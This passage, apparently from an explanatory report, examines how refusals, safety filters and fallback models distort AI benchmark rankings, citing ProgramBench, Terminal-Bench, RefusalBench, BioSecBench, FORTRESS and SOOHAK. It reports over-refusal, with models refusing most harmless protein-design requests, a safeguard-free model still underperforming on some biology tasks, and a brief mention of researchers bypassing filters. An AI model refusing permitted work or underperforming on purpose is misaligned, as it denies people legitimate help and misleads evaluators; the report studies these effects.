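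Passing 93% of the tests also doesn't mean solving 93% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues count a task as solved only if the new program passes every test, and none of the nine models they tried in May solved any. The median task has 770 tests, so a program that passes 93% of them still fails about 54. The researchers consider the share of tests passed useful only for comparing models. Anthropic also left out 34 tasks on which the original program passed fewer than 90% of the tests, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with those in the ProgramBench paper.

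Vals AI lists Fable 5 at 2.00%, with a standard error of 0.99 points. This score probably comes from the stricter measure. Four solved tasks out of 200 would give those figures. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 may have solved all four.

If the filters block every task, each way of scoring Fable 5 gives a very different result.

| Version and scoring rule | Share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, refusals-as-errors | 0% |
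| Fable 5, answered-only | No score, because it answered nothing |
| Fable 5, blended with Opus 4.8 | About 79–88%, all from Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 84–93% |

Fable 5 gave no answers of its own here, so analyzing its output can't reveal its ability. Only the Mythos 5 result shows that the underlying model is better at this work than Opus 4.8.

### Why rebuilding a program set off a security filter

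Rebuilding a compiled program resembles the reverse engineering in SRE Bench, which attackers can also use to find flaws in software. However, Yang and colleagues designed ProgramBench to prevent the usual kind of reverse engineering. The agent can run the original program but cannot read its file, so it cannot use tools that translate compiled code back into a readable form. It also has no internet access.

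The agent learns what the program does by trying different inputs. In the four models examined most closely, this probing made up 23% to 34% of each model's actions. Security researchers also feed programs varied inputs to find crashes, and a classifier may not reliably distinguish the two activities.

The tasks posed little danger because all the programs come from open-source projects, so anyone can already read the code that Fable 5 was not allowed to reconstruct. Anthropic appears to have blocked a type of activity regardless of whether the particular program was sensitive.

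Earlier models faced no comparable barrier. The May study included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in 98.1% of its 1,800 runs the agent submitted a solution of its own accord. In nearly all the other runs, the agent ran out of time.

### The report of a first place with no answers

*How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart, reports that Fable 5 scored zero on ProgramBench and still topped the ranking. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some support to the claim that it refused every question, showing a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. But in a fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and its answers could still earn marks.

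The claim about first place cannot be right as it stands. Fable 5 had given no answers, so its score must have been zero, and a model with that score can come first only if every other model also scores zero. They all did on the strict measure in May, but that would have made Fable 5 one of many models tied for first.

The winning score must therefore have come from Opus 4.8 through fallback or from Mythos 5. Machine Heart does not identify the ranking, so it is unclear which. Mythos 5 seems more likely, because a run with 100% fallback would only have put Fable 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8. The article also attributes the refusals to the wrong safeguard, the measure that quietly weakened answers about AI development. Anthropic attributes them to the cybersecurity classifiers.

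The same confusion could affect the next version. AnotherWrapper (2026), an online directory of AI models, ranks Fable 5.1 first on ProgramBench with 87.6%. A figure that high is almost certainly the share of tests passed, and it may be the score of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair, Fable 5.1's safeguards cover the same risky cybersecurity requests as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. ProgramBench starts from compiled programs, so that exception would not obviously unblock its tasks.

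### Which version Anthropic's scores describe

Anthropic chose between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "depending on context" for each test in the June system card. The card's summary table has a column for each model, but only four benchmarks have scores in both columns. The table below shows three of those four, some of the other benchmarks, and ProgramBench, which comes from elsewhere in the card.

| Benchmark | Subject | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
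|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| FrontierCode (Diamond) | Difficult coding tasks | Not reported | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Not reported | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| BioMysteryBench (Hard) | Biology | 46.1% | Not reported | 40% |
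| HealthBench Professional | Health care | 66.0% | Not reported | 56.9% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding programs | 84–93% | Blocked | 79–88% |

According to a note under Anthropic's table, Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8, so they reflect both models. Among the coding benchmarks, Anthropic gives a fallback rate only for Terminal-Bench. The rate hardly matters for SWE-bench Pro, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same. For FrontierCode, readers have neither a Mythos 5 score nor a fallback rate, so they cannot tell how much of the result came from Opus 4.8.

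Mythos 5 is the version shown for most tests of science, mathematics and health, and Fable 5 for several tests of coding and office work. This may depend partly on who ran the test. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its own CursorBench on Fable 5. The Legal Agent Benchmark uses both versions, with Mythos 5 scored on the public tasks and Fable 5 on tasks that the legal AI company Harvey keeps private.

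Whatever the reason, the table has no Fable 5 scores for biology and health, where the filters would have interfered most. The filters blocked almost all biology requests at launch, so a customer whose blocked requests fell back to Opus 4.8 could expect a score close to that model's 40% on the hard part of BioMysteryBench. Anthropic reported 46.1% for Mythos 5.

The labels are easy to mix up. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench.

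For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic again chose the version to suit the test. In the September card's summary, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. A launch table reproduced by Vellum, which sells software for building AI products, lists the public version, Fable 5.1, for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which it scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.

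### What the filters cost on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is the best benchmark for measuring the filters' effect because Anthropic published scores for both versions and a fallback rate. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 trials. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in 93 of them (20.9%).

If those 93 trials counted as failures, Fable 5 would score at most 79.1%, even if it had succeeded in every trial it finished alone. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the filters, scored 88.0%. This rank inversion is clearer than those on the medical exams because Mythos 5 attempted every task, so the comparison requires no guess about how hard the blocked tasks were.

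Fallback prevented the inversion but recovered less than one might expect. If Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 were the same on every task, giving a fifth of the trials to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about a fifth of that lead, or 1.1 points. Fable 5 actually scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the 93 diverted trials account for that whole gap, their success rate was about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have achieved on them.

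The filters may have blocked the kinds of tasks on which the two models differ most, or switching models partway through may have hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the loss, since with 445 trials for each version, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points.

### Why risk assessment needs unfiltered scores

A developer that tested only the filtered model would underestimate what could happen if the filters failed. They did fail in June, when researchers at Amazon bypassed them. Anthropic also thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

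On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8, because the classifiers handed the work to that model. This is evidence that the filter works. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which shows how much capability the filter withholds from Fable 5 users.

Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and gave each pair Mythos 5 and 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered version of a fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better plans than every specialist pair. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

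Six teams are too few to show that the model can replace specialists. But Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence on whether the model could help create new biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for that danger, though much less clearly than earlier models had. In response, it released Fable 5 with new biology classifiers. A test of Fable 5 with those classifiers on would have mainly shown what Opus 4.8 could do.

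Even Mythos 5 has some restrictions. Anthropic ran some of its weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. That version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks. A Mythos 5 score is closer to the model's full capability than a Fable 5 score, but it could still be too low on dangerous subjects.

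### Why they can mislead customers

An unfiltered score may describe a product that most customers cannot buy. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 and gave no score for Fable 5, which got under 56% in Vals AI's test when refusals counted as failures. In September, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1's lead in the life sciences, LatchBio reported that Fable 5.1 had answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP. A drug company would have been wrong to choose Fable 5.1 because of Mythos 5.1's scores.

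According to Anthropic's June summary, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not intervene, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. This is a reasonable guide only when fallback is on. Without it, a developer running ProgramBench would get refusals instead of Opus 4.8's 79–88%.

Unfiltered scores are also harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release, but the public leaderboards had access only to Fable 5.

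Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current public version, advertises "a new bar in coding and the sciences". Its comparison table includes Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 but not Mythos. A biologist would still need to know whether the filters were on during the science tests and whether another model answered any of the questions.

Scores for other companies' models have the same problem. Anthropic took most of the OpenAI and Google figures in its June table from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so they depend on the filter settings those testers used. For Terminal-Bench, the table lists the software used to run GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not their refusal rates. OpenAI has also sent some cybersecurity requests to a fallback model, so a score under one OpenAI model's name could include another model's answers.

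How much an unfiltered score misleads also depends on the customer. Anthropic now lets vetted life-science organisations apply for Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and in September it planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. Its large business customers can also use Claude Security, a tool that runs on Mythos 5.1 and scans their code for vulnerabilities. The Mythos 5.1 biology scores are the relevant ones for a laboratory that passes the vetting, but a laboratory without approval needs scores from Fable 5.1.

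## Benchmarks in which refusing can be the right answer

A low refusal rate isn't enough to make a model deployable, because a good safeguard stops dangerous requests as well as letting harmless ones through. Most capability benchmarks can't measure whether a model does both because they treat every question as one it should answer. Several newer benchmarks also include requests that a model should decline.

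### One task, three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same and the biological risk of the target changes. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin under strict US controls in the dual-use version. "Dual-use" means the work could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

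Each model responded to every prompt five times, and a panel of three AI judges classified most of the replies. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The prompts ask for practical steps to make something more harmful, without giving a medical or defensive reason. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts.

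The models that refused most and least both have drawbacks. Kimi K2.6 refused all the dangerous prompts, but it also refused 91.5% of the requests about harmless human proteins. Llama would lose almost no marks to refusals on a biology leaderboard, but it almost never refused the dangerous prompts.

### Youden's J

To measure how well a model tells dangerous prompts from benign ones, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic that originally rated medical tests:

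*J* = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

*J* is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign ones, 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, and negative for a model that refuses benign prompts at a higher rate.

Two invented models show why the overall refusal rate is not enough. Each receives 100 dangerous and 100 benign prompts.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | *J* |
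|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 10 | 50% | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Model D | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |

Model D does no better than chance at refusing dangerous prompts and answering benign ones. The overall refusal rate limits *J* only when it is very high or very low. A model that refuses 95% of these 200 prompts must refuse at least 90 of the benign ones, so its *J* can't exceed 0.10. The same limit applies to a model that refuses 5%, because it can refuse at most 10 of the dangerous ones.

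RefusalBench has two versions of *J*. Weidener and colleagues mainly use the one that treats the dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones. The other uses the 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | *J*, dual-use | *J*, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
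| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* on both versions, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Ranking the models by refusal rate would have put Kimi K2.6 first if a high rate were taken as a sign of safety, or Llama first if a low rate were taken as a sign of usefulness.

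Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than its predecessors and was worse at telling them apart. Its *J* was 65% lower than that of its predecessors. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could only add refusals of benign and borderline ones. It consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had not, and 21 of them were benign.

Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study, runs a live leaderboard called *RefusalBench*, which had 22 models by November 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts and had a *J* of 0.43, so it had recovered only part of the loss. The company had replaced two of the three AI judges by then, so small differences from the earlier models' scores are unreliable. The leaderboard did not yet include any Fable models.

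### Which prompts count as dangerous

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth on the dual-use version of *J* and second on the should-refuse version, because it refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the plainly dangerous ones.

Whether that is a fault depends on whether the dual-use prompts should be refused. They have a legitimate research purpose, since a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin may well need a protein that binds to it. The should-refuse version is therefore better evidence of whether a model's refusals are correct. But it has only 15 prompts, all with an explicitly harmful purpose, so a model could do well on them and still miss a dangerous request that is worded more carefully.

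*J* also weights both errors equally and does not account for how common dangerous requests are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are dangerous. At its dual-use and benign refusal rates, Grok 4.20 would stop about 82 of them and refuse about 3,000 harmless requests. Opus 4.6 would stop all 100 but refuse about 33,000 harmless requests. Grok has the higher *J*, but a developer who thought any of the 18 missed requests could lead to a catastrophe might still prefer the rates of Opus 4.6.

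Refusal rates can also change with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative prompts on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly when the prompt told the model to refuse if in doubt. For some models, then, a published *J* depends on the system prompt as much as on the model.

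### Partial help

A model can also give part of an answer, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not capture. RefusalBench's judges could label a reply as full compliance, partial compliance, an indirect refusal that steers the user elsewhere, a direct refusal, or no real response.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the dual-use prompts, 17% and 14%. But MiniMax complied fully with 64.7% of them and Gemini with only 16.2%. Gemini gave partial help on another 64.3%, leaving out substantial parts of the answer or adding explicit caveats. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use prompts but gave only partial help on 36.2%.

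Nine of the 18 frontier models showed this pattern, which Weidener and colleagues define as refusing fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answering at least a tenth. The researchers have not yet measured how useful the partial answers would be to an attacker. Some may be full protocols with a disclaimer, while others may contain only harmless background.

### Hazards hidden in a file

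RefusalBench names the risky target in the prompt, so a filter could score well by recognising the names of pathogens and toxins. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) makes this much harder. The benchmark, from LatchBio and American Wetware, has 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a hazard.

In one harmless Routine task, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a researcher developing an antivenom might. In one harmful Red-Team task, the user wants to produce the protein described in an attached file with an uninformative name. This request doesn't mention a toxin, and the agent can discover that the protein is one only by analysing the sequence in the file.

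The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and harness. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, and so would have a negative *J* if Routine tasks counted as benign. The true rates may be slightly higher, because about 10% of the runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those as not blocked.

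Combinations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to the wording of a request. A simpler possible explanation is that some developers made their filters stricter across the board, which would raise both rates. The higher refusal rate on Routine tasks is better evidence that wording matters, because general strictness would not explain it.

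Most refusals came from filters outside the model. For GPT-5.5, these filters blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. A model can find many of the hidden hazards only by examining the data, and an early block prevents this. A low refusal rate on Red-Team tasks can therefore reflect weak biological analysis as well as a permissive policy.

In a second experiment, the agents judged whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of Routine tasks in the Pi harness. The small gain may be due more to greater suspicion of all tasks than to better detection.

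Wintermute and colleagues do not treat the Routine tasks as perfectly safe, and they argue that no single pattern of refusals is right for every product. In *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, whether a model should answer depends partly on who is asking. Of its 542 prompts, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists may need, and 144 are prompts a model should answer for anyone.

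Suppose a model refuses every prompt in the first two groups and answers every prompt in the third. For the general public, it refuses everything it should and nothing else, so its *J* is 1. For verified scientists, the 149 dual-use prompts become legitimate, so the model wrongly refuses 149 of 293 legitimate prompts, or 51%, and its *J* falls to 0.49. The same model is therefore much less deployable in a laboratory than in a public chatbot.

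### A risk score that favours blocking

FORTRESS, a benchmark from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, measures both whether a model refuses and how good its help is. It covers weapons, terrorism, political violence and crime. Each harmful prompt is paired with a benign one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a past crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of that crime.

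Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply would help someone carry out the harmful act. Three AI judges answer them, and the share of "yes" answers, averaged over all the harmful prompts, is the model's risk score. A partly helpful reply therefore adds less to the score than a fully helpful one. A separate over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

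Scale AI ranks models by the risk score alone, which can favour a model that refuses too much. The table shows four models from 2025 or earlier. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two scores, which is roughly equivalent to *J* on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | 100 minus both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 65.97 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 76.57 |
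| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 76.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 25.12 |

Scale AI lists both a risk score and a refusal rate on benign prompts for 26 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, but it refused more than a fifth of the benign prompts and would drop to ninth on a measure that combined the two.

In December 2026, the risk scores of the newest models were close together. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, so their order is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 18.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's old score would still place it just ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Scale AI's table of over-refusal scores does not cover these newer models, so it is unclear how often they refuse harmless requests.

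Even a full set of over-refusal scores would leave out many blocked requests. When a developer's filter blocks a harmful prompt before the model can respond, Scale AI gives the model a risk score of 0 for that prompt, the best possible. It does not count a blocked benign prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore score 0 on both risk and over-refusal.

The opposite happened to Fable 5 on the medical exams, where it lost a mark for every blocked question. The difference could be large for any model with strict external filters. If the same rule applied to GPT-5.5's results on the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, its refusal rate would fall from 44% to about 4%.

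### When declining shows knowledge

In these benchmarks, a refusal is correct because the request is dangerous. Other tests give credit for abstentions, where the model declines because it has no answer.

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematics benchmark that includes 99 flawed problems. Some contradict themselves, some lack a necessary assumption, and others have no unique answer. A model earns the mark only if it recognises the flaw. A refusal that does not engage with the mathematics counts as wrong, so a safety filter that blocked the problem would not earn the mark.

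The benchmark also has two sets of ordinary problems, 340 at graduate or research level (Challenge) and 702 easier ones (Mini). Son and colleagues define a model's "Capability" as the average of its Mini and Challenge scores, and "Avg-R" as the average of all three sets. Both use Pass@3, which gives credit if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Mini | Challenge | Flawed problems | Capability | Avg-R |
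|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.63% | 44.12% | 50.51% | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.48% | 40.88% | 61.62% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| GLM-5 | 71.08% | 18.24% | 73.74% | 44.7% | 54.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads on Capability, but GPT-5 moves ahead when the score includes the flawed problems. GPT-5 recognised 61 of the 99 flaws at least once, compared with 50 for Gemini. GLM-5, an open-weight model, found the most flaws.

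GPT-5's lead depends on counting the best of three attempts. Son and colleagues also report the average success rate over the three attempts, which is closer to what a user gets from asking once. On that measure, GPT-5 found 43.1% of the flaws and Gemini found 41.4%, but Gemini would stay in first place overall because it averages 47.8% across all three sets, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.

Spotting flawed problems also seems to be partly separate from solving hard ones. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used more reasoning effort, its Challenge score rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but its score on flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. A model can't raise its Avg-R by calling every problem flawed, because it would score zero on the other two sets.

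### When declining avoids a wrong answer

A model can also abstain on a sound question because it does not know the answer. OpenAI (2025) tested this when it and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. On tests of hallucination, or made-up information, in which the models had no web access, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined as many as 70% of the questions.

OpenAI's models declined far less often on these tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they gave more correct answers than the Claude models but also many more wrong ones. OpenAI considers it better for an unsure model to decline than to answer wrongly, but it also judged that the Claude models' high refusal rate made them less useful.

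Whether abstaining raises a model's rank depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two models are each right on 40% of the questions they answer, but Model E answers 30 of 100 questions and Model F answers all 100.

| Scoring rule | Model E | Model F | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 12 | 40 | Model F |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 40% | 40% | Tie |
| Correct minus wrong answers | 12 − 18 = −6 | 40 − 60 = −20 | Model E |

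If a wrong answer loses one mark, a model with a probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, marks on average by answering. Answering raises the expected score only if *p* is above one half. At 40%, each answer loses 0.2 marks on average, so Model E scores higher by answering less.

OpenAI concluded that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty. Its SimpleQA results support this only weakly, because the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to wrong answers as OpenAI's o3. If the Claude models knew as much as o3 and skipped the questions they were least sure of, their remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's. So either they knew less than o3, or they were not very good at choosing which questions to skip.

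### Why one refusal column is not enough

The SimpleQA results also include at least one refusal that had nothing to do with uncertainty. When asked where an Indian YouTuber had married in 2021, Opus 4 named the venue and was marked correct, but Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds. The grader had only three labels (correct, incorrect and refused), so it counted this policy refusal together with replies in which a model admitted that it did not know.

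A customer can't tell from a single refusal rate how to get the missing answers. If a model declines 30% of a chemistry test because it doesn't know the facts, web search may solve the problem. OpenAI notes that SimpleQA becomes almost trivial when models can browse. If a filter blocks the same 30%, search will not help, and the customer needs a fallback model or permission to use a version with looser filters.

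A combined refusal rate can also hide changes between versions of a model. A newer version may abstain less often because it has more knowledge, while its safety refusals rise because that knowledge led the developer to add stricter filters. The combined rate could then stay at 30% even though safety filters block users more often.

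## What a ranking can say about model families

A model family is the series of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Claude or GPT. Readers often treat a leaderboard as evidence about whole families and conclude, for instance, that one company has overtaken another in biology. If the models refused some of the questions, that conclusion depends partly on how they would have answered them, which is unknown.

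### A range that needs no guess about the refused questions

Statisticians would treat a refused question as missing data. The model would have given some answer, right or wrong, but the evaluator did not observe it. If a model has a refusal rate of *r* and an answered-only score of *a*, its accuracy on all the questions with its filters off would lie between

(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

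The range runs from the model's score if it had got every refused question wrong, which equals the refusals-as-errors score, to its score if it had got them all right. The range is as wide as the refusal rate, and the only assumption is that the model's other answers would stay the same.

Suppose the best models of two invented families take two tests.

| Test | Model | Refused | Answered-only score | Range for all questions |
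|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Family X | 20% | 90% | 72% to 92% |
| Test 1 | Family Y | 5% | 80% | 76% to 81% |
| Test 2 | Family X | 8% | 90% | 82.8% to 90.8% |
| Test 2 | Family Y | 5% | 80% | 76% to 81% |

The ranges overlap on Test 1, so either model could be more capable. The ranges do not overlap on Test 2, so Family X is ahead no matter how its model would have done on the refused questions. In general, a model with refusal rate *r* and accuracy *a* is certain to lead a rival with refusal rate *s* and accuracy *w* when (1 − *r*)*a* is greater than (1 − *s*)*w* + *s*. Question-by-question results cannot narrow these ranges, because they contain no answers to the refused questions.

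On the medical exam MedQA, Fable 5's range runs from about 80% to 97%, which includes all three rivals' scores. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, another medical exam, its range is about 74% to 82%, entirely above GPT-5's 67.2%.

The range can also rule out refusals as the reason a model ranks below a rival. If even the upper end of the range is below the rival's score, the model would have ranked lower without any filter.

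A claim that one family is better at biology also has to allow for chance in which questions the test's writers chose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set. The ranges above are for benchmark accuracy, but the claim about biology is about generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

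### When answered questions can stand in for refused ones

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about why the answers are missing. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) worked out which assumptions are enough. They studied programs that sort inputs into categories and may decline to answer. They wanted to estimate each program's "counterfactual score", the score it would have had if it could not decline. In one of their examples, a customer can try only the free version of a service, which declines some requests, but wants to know how good the paid version would be with no requests declined. An outside evaluator who has access to Fable 5 but wants to know about Mythos 5 has much the same problem.

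The answered-only score equals the counterfactual score if refusals are a random sample of the questions. Choe and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a filter aimed at biology clearly does not refuse questions at random. They show that two weaker conditions are sufficient.

One condition is that answers are "missing at random", a term from the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Despite the name, this allows a model to refuse biology questions far more often than history questions. It requires only that, for any given question, the model's chance of refusing doesn't depend on whether its answer would have been right. The other condition, positivity, is that the model has at least a small chance of answering each question. If it always refuses a question, no amount of testing can show how it would have answered.

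Some filtered questions meet the positivity condition, meaning the model has some chance of answering them, and others don't. Wintermute and colleagues saw refusals vary between runs of the same task, so asking again can get an answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions every time, 30 of them half the time, and the last 10 never. Of the answers it gives, 90% are right in the first group and 60% in the second. A single run yields about 75 answers, 63 of them correct, for an answered-only score of 84%. Counting each answer from the second group twice makes up for the missing half, and the estimate for the first 90 questions falls to 80%. Because the model's answers to the last 10 questions could have been all wrong or all right, its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

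The missing-at-random condition can fail too. Choe and colleagues assume that a program has one fixed prediction for each input. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and some filters read the answer as well as the question. A complete, correct laboratory protocol might trigger such a filter when a vague and wrong one would not. The answers that passed would then be worse than the blocked ones, even for the same question.

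### Matching, weighting and modelling difficulty

Most evaluators will not run every question many times, but they can adjust for refusals in other ways. An invented test with 60 physics and 40 biology questions shows how much the choice of method matters. Model G answers all the physics questions and gets 54 right. It refuses 30 of the biology questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Model H refuses nothing and gets 51 physics and 24 biology questions right, including 7 of the 10 biology questions that Model G answered.

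| Method | Model G | Model H | Assumption about the 30 refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-assumption range | 62% to 92% | 75% | None |
| Answered-only score | 88.6% | 75% | G would do as well on them as on the 70 it answered |
| Matched items | 88.6% | 82.9% | None, but the result covers only 70 questions |
| Weighting by subject | 86% | 75% | G would do as well on them as on the biology it answered |
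| Question difficulty | about 82% | 75% | G's advantage over H would be the same on them |

A matched-item comparison cuts Model G's lead from nearly 14 points to under 6, because the 30 questions it refused were harder than average for Model H. The comparison is fair for the 70 shared questions, but extending it to the whole test assumes the lead would be the same on the other 30. Adding models also shrinks the shared set. On RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so a matched comparison that included it would keep about four of the 47.

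Weighting by subject means averaging a model's accuracy in each subject, with each subject counted in proportion to its share of the full test. Physics makes up 60% of the test and biology 40%, so Model G's scores of 90% in physics and 80% in biology give it a weighted accuracy of 86%.

Such weighting would matter a good deal in *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for biological hazards. Models had to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences, so it answered only 29 toxin stand-ins and 82 benign sequences. A screener that called everything benign would be right on 50% of the full set but 74% of the sequences Opus 4.8 answered. Weighting the two classes equally brings that screener back to 50%, but it cannot correct for refusals that fell on the trickier sequences within each class.

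Weighting can also fail when subjects are too broad. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of those to design an enzyme and all of those to make a protein more stable. An evaluator who treated protein design as one subject would be using mostly structure prediction results to stand in for enzyme design results.

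A statistical model of question difficulty uses the other models' results to estimate how hard the refused questions were. Keller and colleagues tried out this kind of model, a generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In its simplest form,

log(odds of a correct answer) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Under this equation, the ratio between two models' odds is the same for every question. Model G's odds were about 1.6 times Model H's in physics and 1.7 times in biology. Model H got 17 of the 30 refused questions right, so its odds were 17 to 13. Multiplying those odds by 1.6 gives Model G a 68% chance of getting each refused question right, which would add about 20 correct answers and bring its total to 82%.

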